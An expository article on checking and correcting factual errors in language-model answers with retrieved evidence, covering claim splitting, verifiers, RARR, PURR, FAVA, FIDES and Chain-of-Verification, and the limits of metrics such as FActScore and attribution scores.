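# Checking and correcting factual errors in language-model answers with retrieved evidence

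## How a model's answer is checked and corrected against sources

Large language models write fluent answers that mix true statements with false ones. Developers can try to reduce the errors by retraining a model or by giving it documents to read before it writes. Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct the finished answer. A program splits the answer into single statements, searches the web or a document collection for evidence on each, and rewrites those that fail the check. Whether this improves the answer depends on how accurately the automatic checker judges statements and how often the program changes true ones.

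A model asked about the Second Punic War might answer, "The war set Rome against Carthage. It ended in 301 BC. No other ancient war makes such a gripping story." The first sentence is correct, the second is wrong because the war ended in 201 BC, and the third is an opinion.

### From draft to revised answer

The program first decomposes the answer into claims, each a single factual statement worded so that someone could check it alone. "It ended in 301 BC" cannot be checked alone, so the program replaces the pronoun to give "The Second Punic War ended in 301 BC." Deciding how finely to split the answer is harder. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a population figure for France that holds for 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. Nobody can tell whether the figure is right without the year and the boundaries, but if one claim includes everything, a wrong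 year makes the whole claim false. Some sentences also have two readings that the context cannot decide between. Claimify, the extraction tool described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), identifies these sentences.

The program then sets aside whatever no source could settle. In this example, it sets aside the sentence about the gripping story, which goes into the final answer unchanged. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because a claim wrongly set aside never gets checked. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023) had annotators work through the whole process on 94 ChatGPT answers, most of them picked because they seemed likely to contain errors. When the researchers had ChatGPT do the sorting, it dismissed 46 of the 277 sentences that the annotators had marked as worth checking.

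Each remaining claim needs a search query. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) told a language model to write queries that target the concrete facts in a claim, use wording likely to appear in official releases or news reports, and include enough context to distinguish similar names. A query about the Second Punic War, for example, must keep the word "Second" because Rome and Carthage fought three wars. The search returns evidence, often as snippets, the short extracts of a page that a search engine shows, but it often returns the wrong evidence. Wang and colleagues collected five passages for each of 661 claims, and annotators could not judge 222 of those claims without searching further by hand. These included 76 of the 159 false claims in the set, so a checker limited to the first search would have lacked the evidence needed to identify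 almost half of the errors.

A component called the verifier, usually a language model itself, now compares claim and evidence and gives a verdict:

- **Supported:** the evidence backs the claim.
- **Refuted:** the evidence contradicts it.
- **Not settled:** the evidence does neither, or conflicting passages leave the matter open.

Niwa and colleagues tie each verdict to a stated date, because a claim about a company's chief executive can be true in January and false in June. The claim about Rome and Carthage is supported, but a passage that gives the year as 201 BC refutes the date.

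The "not settled" label deserves more attention than it usually gets, because how a system treats unsettled claims can affect far more text than how it treats clear errors. Of the 1,913 claims that Niwa and colleagues had people label, 559 were unsettled and 250 were refuted. Many systems merge the two labels into "not supported". A true claim for which the search found nothing then gets the same label as a false one, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*.

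When the verifier flags a claim, Wang and colleagues' reviser can delete it, delete part of it, or replace one part with another. In the example, the reviser replaces 301 with 201, and the program then rejoins the claims in their original order. A good revision needs both attribution, meaning that an identified source supports the revised text, and preservation, meaning that the original wording and intent survive as far as possible. Preservation is hard to measure automatically. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's revisions scored better than GPT-4's on word overlap and edit distance, but human raters preferred GPT-4's in 43 of 66 choices.

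Some systems finish by running the verifier on the revised text, because the language model may have introduced new errors while revising.

### Why check after writing

Retrieval-augmented generation, the more familiar way to bring in sources, searches first and gives the model the passages before it writes. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) describe RARR, an early system, as reversing that order. The model first drafts an answer from what it absorbed in training, and RARR then searches for evidence and edits the draft. The model can therefore organise and phrase the answer freely, and the search starts from definite statements instead of a question.

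Checking an answer after it is written also makes corrections easier to trace. A reader who doubts the change of year from 301 to 201 can look at the one claim and one snippet that led to it. Tracing a sentence to its source is much harder when the model is given passages before it answers. Gao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models given documents sometimes add outside material, ignore the documents or contradict them.

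When a system uses a draft answer to search for evidence, the draft's mistakes can send the search in the wrong direction. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) recommends correction after writing when the model can't be retrained, but warns of two weaknesses. A system that drafts and checks with the same model may repeat its own mistake, and a system with a single search channel misses whatever that channel lacks.

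### Supported is not the same as true

A verdict of "supported" means that a source backs the claim, but the claim can still be false. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the question is who holds the office today, a verifier that checks answers perfectly against that passage would approve the old name, which is wrong, and flag the correct one. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for their own system for this reason.

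The choice of source greatly affects how many claims are found to be supported. Amatya and colleagues checked claims from model-written biographies against web search, then checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia article. The article passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

### Repairs, damage and false alarms

Revision can repair a false claim, but it can also leave it false or introduce an error into a true one. A false claim may remain because the verifier missed it or because the reviser replaced one wrong date with another. Suppose the draft had correctly dated the end of the Second Punic War to 201 BC, but the search had returned a snippet about the First Punic War, which ended in 241 BC. If the verifier confuses the two wars, it flags the correct date and the reviser changes it to 241 BC. Checking the revised claim against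 the same snippet would not catch the error, since the two now agree.

This kind of damage, over-correction, also includes true claims that the reviser weakens or deletes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 15 correct claims that the verifier marked as refuted and the reviser turned into errors. Huang rightly argues that researchers should count corrections and regressions separately. A system that corrects ten claims and ruins ten others has the same accuracy as one that does nothing.

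Most damage begins when the verifier flags a correct claim, which is called a false alarm. Flag precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags. The counts below are invented, but they roughly match the rates that Wang and colleagues measured for their best checker, GPT-4 with Google search.

| | Wrong claims | True claims | Total |
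|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 65 | 69 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The verifier catches 16 of the 20 wrong claims, a recall of 80%, but only 16 of its 31 flags are correct, a precision of about 52%. Nearly half the flags fall on true claims because true claims outnumber wrong ones four to one. Precision drops further when the draft is more accurate. If only 5 claims in 100 were wrong and the verifier had the same error rates, it would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 18 true claims, for a precision of 18%. Whether revision is worth doing then depends on how many errors it repairs for each true claim it damages.

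Those rates date from 2023, but VeriScore, an automatic checker from 2024, was also more reliable when it accepted claims than when it rejected them. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators label 300 claims and compared the results with VeriScore's. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The 65% overstates its precision in flagging errors, because the comparison also counted a rejection as right when the evidence was inconclusive.

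### Factual precision and FActScore

Researchers also need a score for a whole answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. For an answer *y* and a source *C*:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

For an answer *y*, *f(y)* is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. A model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts it does not refuse. Suppose an answer makes five claims: the Second Punic War set Rome against Carthage, it began in 218 BC, Hannibal crossed the Alps, Rome won, and the war ended in 301 BC. An encyclopedia would support all but the last, so *f(y)* is 0.8.

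Min and colleagues tested the measure on biographies of 183 people, with human annotators checking the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT, as it was in early 2023, scored 58%. Because the labelling cost about $4 per biography, they also built an automatic version. Using the best variant for each model, its average came within two percentage points of the human score. A close average can hide wrong verdicts on individual claims, however. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model did, but its errors leaned towards "supported", while the smaller model's errors ran in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average. This cancelling doesn't help a system that revises answers, because it acts on each verdict separately.

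The measure is still in use. *It's All Training* (2026) applies it with a language model as judge and three labels instead of two. Its limitations are well known, and Min and colleagues listed several of them. The measure doesn't penalize omissions. They show a short biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The measure also weights every claim equally. If the question was when the war ended, the five-claim answer above gets its one important claim wrong and still scores 0.8.

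The most troublesome property of precision is that a model can raise it by writing less. The answer scores 1.0 if the model deletes only the wrong date, but also if it deletes everything except the line about Rome and Carthage. One of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested cut biographies to about a sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, and got the highest precision of any model in the comparison. True claims that have nothing to do with the question also distort the score, because they count in full. When the researchers filtered them out, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length. A precision figure for a revised answer therefore means little without the number of claims. SAFE, a later method that rates long answers with web search, includes that number in its score.

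### Correcting claims before language-model editors

Researchers were using evidence to correct claims before the method was applied to chatbot answers. Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, worked with single sentences that people had written from Wikipedia and, in many cases, deliberately falsified. Because few datasets paired false sentences with their corrections, they instead trained a model to restore blanked-out words in a claim using retrieved passages. To correct a new claim, the system masked the suspect words and filled in replacements. The correction had to address the actual error. For example, "France is in South America" should become "France is in Europe", not "France is a republic", which is equally well supported but doesn't correct the location. Human raters found that the best system trained this way corrected 24% of claims, compared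 with 69% for one trained on real pairs and given the right evidence.

Finding the suspect words turned out to be the main difficulty. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the wrong date used above. If "301" is masked, the model can fill in the right year, but if "ended" is masked, the error remains. The paper avoids the problem by inserting errors into true sentences and training a corrector on the resulting pairs. *PivotFEC* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT, given eight examples and no mask, beat the best masking system by about three points on SARI. This metric scores the words an edit keeps, deletes and adds against a reference correction. Some newer systems still use masking. In *Mask-to-Correct+* (Santra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a language model fills the gaps using results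 from several search methods, and a vote decides the final correction. Meanwhile, RARR had applied the same routine of searching and editing to whole passages written by language models, rather than single sentences written by people.

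## RARR: searching for evidence, then editing the text

RARR stands for "Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision". Gao and colleagues wanted an editor that could handle any passage from any language model, so instead of training one on a particular kind of text, they gave PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, a few worked examples for each step. The rest of the system is Google Search and a smaller model that ranks search results by relevance.

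### How RARR revises a passage

One worked example is a short passage about the nose. It states that the nose switches back and forth between nostrils, that it switches about every 45 minutes during sleep, that this prevents a buildup of mucus, and that the switching is called the nasal cycle.

PaLM first writes questions about everything in the passage that needs checking. In the example, the questions are whether the nose switches between nostrils, how often, why, and what the nasal cycle is. A single attempt may miss something, so RARR samples the questions three times and pools the results. Many later systems use separate claims instead of questions. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 passages by hand, the questions fully covered more than 80% of them.

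For each question, RARR retrieves five web pages and slides a four-sentence window along each page. The ranking model scores every window for relevance, and RARR keeps only the best one. In the example, the passage for the question of how often the nostrils switch gives an average of about two hours, based on a small study from 2016.

RARR then runs an agreement check, its version of a verifier. PaLM writes the answer that the draft implies and the answer that the evidence implies, then decides whether they match. Here the draft implies 45 minutes and the evidence implies two hours, so they don't match. RARR has no verdict for unsettled claims, and it leaves the text unchanged unless the check finds a disagreement.

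When the check finds a disagreement with the evidence, PaLM identifies the wrong words and corrects them with as few other changes as possible, so "45 minutes" becomes "2 hours". PaLM occasionally rewrote much more of the passage to make it more like the source, so RARR rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the passage. It then moves to the next question and checks the edited text.

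Even this hand-written example contains a mistake. The draft gave a figure for sleep, but the evidence gives a general average, so the passage doesn't support the revised sentence's claim of two hours for sleep.

Finally, RARR attaches a report of at most five evidence passages, choosing the set that best covers all the questions. The limit keeps the report short enough for people to read, and Gao and colleagues found in a review of 30 examples that five passages were enough to support a whole text.

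### Scoring attribution and preservation

To measure attribution, annotators read each sentence of the revised text beside the evidence report. A sentence scores 1 if at least one passage supports everything in it, and 0 otherwise. For a revised text *y* with sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a report *A*, attribution is the average:

$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{AIS}(s_i, A)$$

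AIS, short for "Attributable to Identified Sources", is the name of an earlier annotation scheme that supplied the yes-or-no judgement. For cheaper testing during development, Gao and colleagues replaced the annotators with a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The automatic score takes the best-matching passage *e* for each sentence:

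$$\text{Attr}_{\text{auto}}(y, A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{e \in A} \text{NLI}(e, s_i)$$

An editor could easily cheat on either score. If it deleted the answer and pasted in any page from the search results, attribution would be perfect, because a page always supports itself. The revised text also has to resemble the original *x*, so a second score counts the characters that changed:

$$\text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x, y) = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x, y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

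Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Changing "45 minutes" to "2 hours" takes seven of these in a passage of 170 characters, which gives a preservation of 0.96. Annotators also judge whether the revision completely keeps the intent of the original. If it doesn't, preservation for that passage drops to zero:

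$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = \text{Pres}_{\text{intent}}(x, y) \cdot \text{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x, y)$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F1_{AP} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Attr} \cdot \text{Pres}}{\text{Attr} + \text{Pres}}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either attribution or preservation is low. A pasted-in page with an attribution of 1 and a preservation of 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.5, but its harmonic mean is 0.

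None of these scores measures whether the revised text is true, so we can't use them to tell how often RARR damaged true claims. The instructions for judging intent told annotators to ignore differences in factual detail. In one sample pair, the two passages gave Britain's health service budgets of £176.5bn and £118bn, and the correct rating was "very similar". An edit that replaces a right figure with a wrong one can therefore keep the top intent score and barely lower the character-based score. If a source supports the wrong figure, the attribution score also rises.

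### RARR against EFEC and LaMDA

Gao and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of text, with 150 test passages for each. PaLM wrote answers to factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and chains of reasoning for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA. LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, wrote replies to conversations from QReCC. Additional passages from GPT-3 showed similar trends on the automatic scores.

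One of the systems compared with RARR was EFEC, Thorne and Vlachos's claim corrector, in the version trained on real pairs of false and corrected sentences. Both systems received the same evidence so that the comparison would test their editing. In its original tests, EFEC was sensitive to poor evidence, correcting 69% of claims with hand-picked passages but 49% with retrieved ones. One of the masking systems in the same study, given evidence that didn't name the broadcaster, changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV", which removed the error but left hardly any information.

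The other rival was LaMDA itself, which could already draft a reply, search for evidence and rewrite the draft. Google had trained it on examples in which crowdworkers looked up the model's statements and corrected them. *LaMDA* (2022) includes an example of how freely it rewrote. A draft reply said that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The searches found no support for this, and the final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement. That suits a conversation, but it drops the original claim without correcting it.

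The table gives the human judgements, in percent, with the harmonic mean in the last column.

| Text | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Intent preserved | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 26.0 | 24.9 |
| | RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 90.0 | 57.0 |
| StrategyQA | EFEC | 24.5 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
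| | RARR | 24.5 | 31.5 | 92.6 | 45.9 |
| QReCC | EFEC | 13.2 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 | 27.1 | 21.3 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 | 28.3 | 95.6 | 41.5 |

LaMDA's starting scores differ because each text is scored against the evidence that the system itself retrieved.

EFEC reached the highest attribution on all three tasks, mostly by deleting text. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, said the commission was created in 2014, and wrongly dated its report to 2016. EFEC cut the passage to a single sentence about the commission's creation in 2014, which the evidence fully supported. RARR changed only the report's date, from 2016 to 2015. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the systems are not directly comparable. EFEC was trained on single sentences rather than longer passages, and LaMDA was not trained to stay close to a draft.

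RARR leads in the last column because of its preservation score, and it improved attribution only modestly. On Natural Questions, more than half of the sentences still lacked support after editing. When the researchers edited 30 passages themselves until the evidence supported every sentence, they kept 88% of the text, which gives an F1 of 93.6.

Much of the gap comes from sentences that RARR leaves unchanged because it finds no evidence for or against them. Some of these need no source, such as the statement that video games require electricity, for which a search mostly returns pages about other things. Others are inventions that a stricter editor would delete. RARR also has trouble with obscure subjects. In summaries of news articles, a search for where a "John Doe" lives could return pages about a different John Doe, and RARR's edits slightly lowered automatic attribution, from 18.3 to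 16.9.

These scores come from 2022 models, and newer models have since overtaken PaLM, LaMDA and GPT-3. The drafts that RARR corrected contained errors that a current model would often avoid, and a current model would probably read the evidence better as the editor. The study's results are consistent with this, since the automatic F1 on Natural Questions fell from 68.1 to 64.4 when a PaLM of 62 billion parameters replaced the large one throughout. Using the small model only to write the questions lowered F1 by less than one point, so most of the loss came from the revision stage.

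### What the agreement check and the questions contribute

Gao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without the agreement check, PaLM edited the text for every passage that the search returned. One draft stated that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The retrieved passage described ships' ballast water as a major pathway for non-native marine species in general. It didn't mention this starfish or contradict the draft, but the editor replaced "ocean currents" with "ballast water" anyway. On Natural Questions, removing the check lowered preservation from 89.6 to 82.6 and automatic attribution from 54.9 to 50.6, so the extra edits changed more text and left less of it supported. On StrategyQA, however, attribution rose slightly, from 45.1 to 46.9.

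Replacing the questions hurt the scores less. When RARR used each sentence of the draft as a search query, its F1 was almost unchanged on Natural Questions (67.8, against 68.1 with questions) and slightly higher on StrategyQA (61.2, against 60.0). Part of the reason is that PaLM's answers often resembled Wikipedia, so their sentences matched Wikipedia articles well. After the researchers excluded Wikipedia from the search, questions did better than sentences on both tasks.

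They were also concerned that a sentence used as a query tends to find pages that agree with it. One draft stated that California produces more peaches than any other state. Searching with that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. Searching with a neutral question about which state produces the most peaches found a newer article that ranked South Carolina first, and RARR edited the draft to match. The edit reduced preservation, so the version that had found the contrary evidence got the lower score.

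However, California has long ranked first by a wide margin in US crop statistics, so the newer article was probably wrong and the edit probably made a true claim false. A neutral question is more likely to turn up disagreement, but RARR keeps only one passage per question, so it has no second source to compare with that passage.

### Edits that went wrong

The agreement check stops some needless edits, but it can fail when a passage only seems to answer the same question. A draft about the police series *In the Heat of the Night* correctly stated that it aired on NBC from 1988. The search returned a listing for the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. RARR replaced NBC with MeTV but kept the original dates. The listing was accurate, but it concerned a later broadcast. RARR compares two answers to a question without checking that they refer to the same time, so a current fact can overwrite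 a historical one.

In another case, a correct edit introduced a contradiction. The question was whether Homer Simpson needs both hands to count to five on his fingers. The draft said he has five fingers on each hand and concluded that one hand was enough. RARR found that he has four on each hand and corrected the number but not the conclusion, so the revised passage says he can count to five on a hand with four fingers. RARR edits one disputed point at a time and has no step for finding later sentences that depend on it.

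To test whether such errors mattered in use, Gao and colleagues had PaLM answer the original questions from the revised passages. On Natural Questions, RARR's revisions improved accuracy by roughly 5%. On StrategyQA, where the answer depends on a chain of reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 2.6% with every editor they tested. They suspect that the drop came from misleading search results and from conclusions left uncorrected, as in the Homer Simpson case. The drop was small, but it happened even though the revised passages were better supported by evidence.

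In the study, RARR made no edits to 90% of the Natural Questions passages whose sentences were almost all supported from the start. Some of its edits to the other 10% may have been harmless, so that figure is not a rate of damage. The later audit of answers about cardiology guidelines counted damaged claims directly.

### Smaller trained editors

RARR was slow and needed a lot of computing power. Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) reported in *PURR* that editing one statement took about 40 seconds on dozens of Google's specialised chips. The team, several of whom had worked on RARR, replaced its large prompted model with a small trained one that needed about two seconds on a single graphics card.

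Chen and colleagues trained their editor on correct text with errors inserted, as He, Zhang and colleagues did. They searched the web with about 6,000 questions, then used GPT-3.5 to summarise the best passages into a clean statement and then to insert wrong dates, swapped names and similar errors. The dataset cost roughly $250.

PURR kept RARR's questions, web search and five-passage report. It replaced the separate agreement check and one-at-a-time edits with a trained editor that takes in all the evidence together and either changes the text or leaves it as it is. On the same test passages, PURR had a higher automatic F1 than RARR on all three tasks, for example 72.2 against 67.2 on Natural Questions. No human judges took part, so these results show that PURR's text was better supported and less changed, but not whether it was true.

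To find the causes of the remaining problems, Chen and colleagues examined 20 revised passages with low attribution. They blamed the search for nine, incomplete questions for seven and the editor for one. This count may understate the editor's errors, because choosing passages with low attribution leaves out wrong edits that a source happens to support. The MeTV error, for example, might have been left out for this reason.

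The one editor error involved a draft that credited the surgeon James Marion Sims with the first caesarean section, in the United States in 1846. The evidence mentioned an operation in 1610, and the editor changed the date to 1610 and the country to the United Kingdom while still crediting Sims. The automatic attribution score rose from 0 to 0.20 even though the new text is absurd.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, took the idea of inserted errors further. Their editor, FAVA, is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted six types of error. FAVA labels each error by type. It replaces wrong names and relations, and marks contradicted sentences, inventions, opinions and unverifiable statements for removal. These removals address RARR's tendency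 to keep claims it can't support, but FAVA may also delete a true statement because five retrieved Wikipedia passages don't mention it.

Mishra and colleagues used FActScore to score biographies before and after editing. FAVA raised the score of ChatGPT's biographies from 66.7 to 70.0 and that of a weaker model, Alpaca 13B, from 42.5 to 51.8. When ChatGPT was prompted to do the same job with retrieved documents, it lowered the score of its own biographies by 4 points. Since FActScore measures precision, deletions can account for part of FAVA's gain.

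People also checked the edits in 50 outputs from each system and judged 63.5% of FAVA's correct, against 17.2% of ChatGPT's. Training clearly helped, but more than a third of FAVA's edits were still wrong. In text written by ChatGPT, FAVA flagged 90% of the sentences that annotators had marked as containing an error, but 31% of the sentences it flagged contained none.

Later work has applied the approach to newer models. *FRED* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, detected errors in Mishra and colleagues' data better than o3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

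### Claims in place of questions

Other developers kept RARR's prompts but changed what goes into the search. Some kept almost the whole procedure. *Fanar* (2025) describes an Arabic AI platform where users can turn on a service that looks up evidence for a finished response and edits the response as little as possible.

FIDES makes a bigger change. It splits the draft into self-contained claims and searches with each one instead of with generated questions. RAC and FactCorrector also work claim by claim. FIDES keeps the five web pages, the four-sentence windows, the single best passage and the check before each edit. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that generated questions miss some facts and stray to others. For a draft that called Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, one question was how tall the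 mountain is.

Yan and colleagues also object to the automatic attribution score. It uses the best-matching passage for each sentence, so adding passages can never lower it, even if most of them are irrelevant. They added a measure of how much of the evidence supports at least one sentence of the answer, and combined the two into an F1 score. This isn't comparable with RARR's F1 because it leaves out preservation. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, FIDES scored 0.714 and their rerun of RARR scored 0.534. Using questions instead of claims, as RARR does, lowered FIDES's score to 0.602.

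Most of this advantage comes from finding support rather than correcting errors. In the same test, editing raised FIDES's attribution only from 0.665 to 0.681, and RARR's from 0.508 to 0.556. The result also does not resolve the peach problem. Searching with a claim as the query may return pages that repeat it, and a score that counts supporting passages will then rise whether the claim is true or false.

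Editing lowered the scores in some of the tests. Yan and colleagues suggest that the verifier missed small errors or that the editor introduced new ones. They report "abnormal editing" rates of 44% for GPT-3.5, 35% for Gemini 1.0 and Llama 2, and 20% for Llama 3. These rates seem to be the share of test configurations in which a score fell after editing, not the share of individual edits that did harm.

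## Chain-of-Verification: asking separate questions about a draft

RARR generates questions about a draft and searches the web for answers. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) generates similar questions, but the model answers them itself, without search. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and named search as an obvious extension. Other researchers have built similar systems that use search. CoVe shows how many errors a model can correct without retrieved evidence, so comparing it with these systems shows how much the evidence helps.

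### From a draft to a checked list

The paper's main example is a request to name politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft began with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, but Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston.

CoVe has four steps. The model first drafts a response as it normally would. It then uses the request and the draft to write questions that test the facts, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" Next it answers the questions, giving Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Finally, it uses the draft, questions and answers to write a new response. The revised list keeps Trump, drops Clinton and Bloomberg, and includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

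The same model carries out every step. In most of the experiments, this was Llama 65B, a Meta model from early 2023, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested four variants, which differ mainly in the text in the model's context while it answers the questions.

| Variant | How the model answers the questions | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | In the same prompt that plans them | The draft and all the questions |
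| Two-step | In a second prompt | All the questions, without the draft |
| Factored | In a separate prompt for each question | One question |
| Factor+revise | As in factored, followed by a prompt that compares each answer with the draft | One question while answering, then the draft as well while comparing |

The comparison in factor+revise does the job of a verifier. In the other variants, the model has to notice any disagreement while it rewrites.

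Factor+revise can also remove true content from a draft. In one example, the model was asked for the main cause of the Mexican–American War. It wrote that the war followed the annexation of Texas in 1845, and that Mexico still considered Texas its territory despite the secession of Texas in "the 1835 Texas Revolution". When asked separately, the model dated the secession to 1836, so the comparison flagged the draft's date. That date was at worst imprecise, since the revolution began in 1835 and Texas declared independence in 1836. But the final version omits the whole clause, including Mexico's claim to Texas, which no question had tested and which best explained the war.

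Factor+revise also needs many prompts: one for the draft, one per sentence to plan questions, and two per fact to answer and compare. A draft with 10 sentences and 20 facts would take 51 prompts, although many can run at the same time.

### Why a model can catch its own mistakes

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Wikidata, a public database, to build 56 list questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" About 17% of the entries in Llama's drafts were correct, but when the model answered a separate question about each entry, it was right about 70% of the time.

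The New York example suggests why. Clinton was a senator for New York and Bloomberg was the city's mayor, so both names fit a list of New York politicians. Answering a question about Clinton's birthplace requires one specific fact, which the model had learned but hadn't used when writing the list.

If 17 of 100 draft entries are right, and the check gives the correct result for 70% of both the right and the wrong entries, about 12 right entries and 25 wrong ones survive. Precision rises from 17% to 32%, which matches the 0.32 that the factored variant reached. The gain is not fourfold because the 17% measures the accuracy of the draft entries, while the 70% measures the accuracy of the check.

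Chain-of-Verification works better when the model can't see its draft while answering the verification questions, because a model that sees its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. On list questions, the joint variant, which leaves the draft visible, had a precision of 0.29, while the two-step variant, which hides it, did best at 0.36. Two-step still answers all the questions in one prompt, so hiding the draft seems to matter more than separating the questions from each other. On biographies, the factored variant, which answers each question in a separate prompt, scored 63.7 on FActScore, a measure of factual precision, compared with 60.8 for joint.

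A yes/no question repeats part of the draft, because it contains the claim it is supposed to test. ChatGPT tended to agree with questions such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" whether the claim was right or wrong. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no questions on a harder set of lists, based on Wikipedia categories such as Mexican animated horror films. With the factored variant, precision was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes/no questions. With the joint variant, which shows the model the draft whichever type of question is used, precision was 0.15 for both. With only 55 test lists, these differences are suggestive, but they fit the explanation that yes/no questions do worse because they repeat the draft's claims.

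### How much true content the corrections cost

The table shows the best variant for each task, which was two-step for the Wikidata lists and factor+revise for the biographies.

| | Precision | Correct items per answer | Wrong items per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata lists | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.59 → 0.38 | 2.95 → 0.68 |
| Biographies | 55.9 → 71.4 (FActScore) | about 9.3 → 8.8 | about 7.3 → 3.5 |

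The biography counts are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the average score. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. A "wrong" fact here is one for which FActScore's automatic checker found no support.

The biographies lost about 5% of their supported facts and about half of their unsupported ones, while the lists lost 36% of their correct entries. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of correct content as relatively small in both cases, which is fair for the biographies but too generous for the lists. The final lists averaged 0.38 correct names each, so at least 62% of them had no correct names.

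CoVe still seems worth using on these drafts, because it removed about 11 wrong entries for every right one. But most of the entries in these drafts were wrong. If a draft had 90 right entries and 10 wrong ones, the same removal rates would take out about 8 wrong entries and 32 right ones. A large gain on poor drafts is therefore weak evidence that CoVe would improve good ones, though this example is not a forecast for current systems, since a better model would probably also check better.

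CoVe can also add correct content. On 418 short factual questions with several answers each, the factored variant raised recall, the share of all the correct answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. It also raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50.

The number of surviving facts also matters when comparing CoVe with other methods. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers from a model and looks for statements that the samples don't consistently support. In a strict setting, it raised the FActScore of GPT-3's biographies to 76.5, higher than CoVe's 68.6, but left only 3 facts per biography, compared with CoVe's 9.

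### Answering the questions with search

Without retrieval, a model can't use Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) to correct errors about facts it never learned. When writing biographies, PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, had a lower average FActScore than Llama with CoVe (61.6 against 71.4) but scored higher on the most obscure people. Its biographies were also much longer, with about 25 supported facts each.

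*Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses search to answer questions about a model's chain of reasoning, where one wrong fact can lead to a wrong conclusion. The program samples several chains and leaves the answer alone if most of them agree on it. Otherwise, it writes a question for each sentence of the reasoning, searches for evidence and replaces the sentence with an answer based on what it finds. In one case, the model had written that the footballer John Nyskohus played for a Norwegian team, and the search found that he had played for Adelaide City.

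The wording of the question also affects which evidence is retrieved. Suppose the task is to name the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the draft identifies the president as John Kennedy. Asking for Kennedy's birthday would return pages about Kennedy. Verify-and-Edit instead uses the question "Which US president was born on 4 August 1961?", which leads to Barack Obama.

The model then answers the original question again from the edited reasoning. RARR lacked this step, so it corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers but left the conclusion unchanged. On a set of questions that require several facts, Verify-and-Edit answered 33.6% correctly, compared with 27.7% for taking the most common answer from GPT-3's samples. *CheckRLM* (2026) uses retrieved documents to correct each step earlier, while the model is still reasoning.

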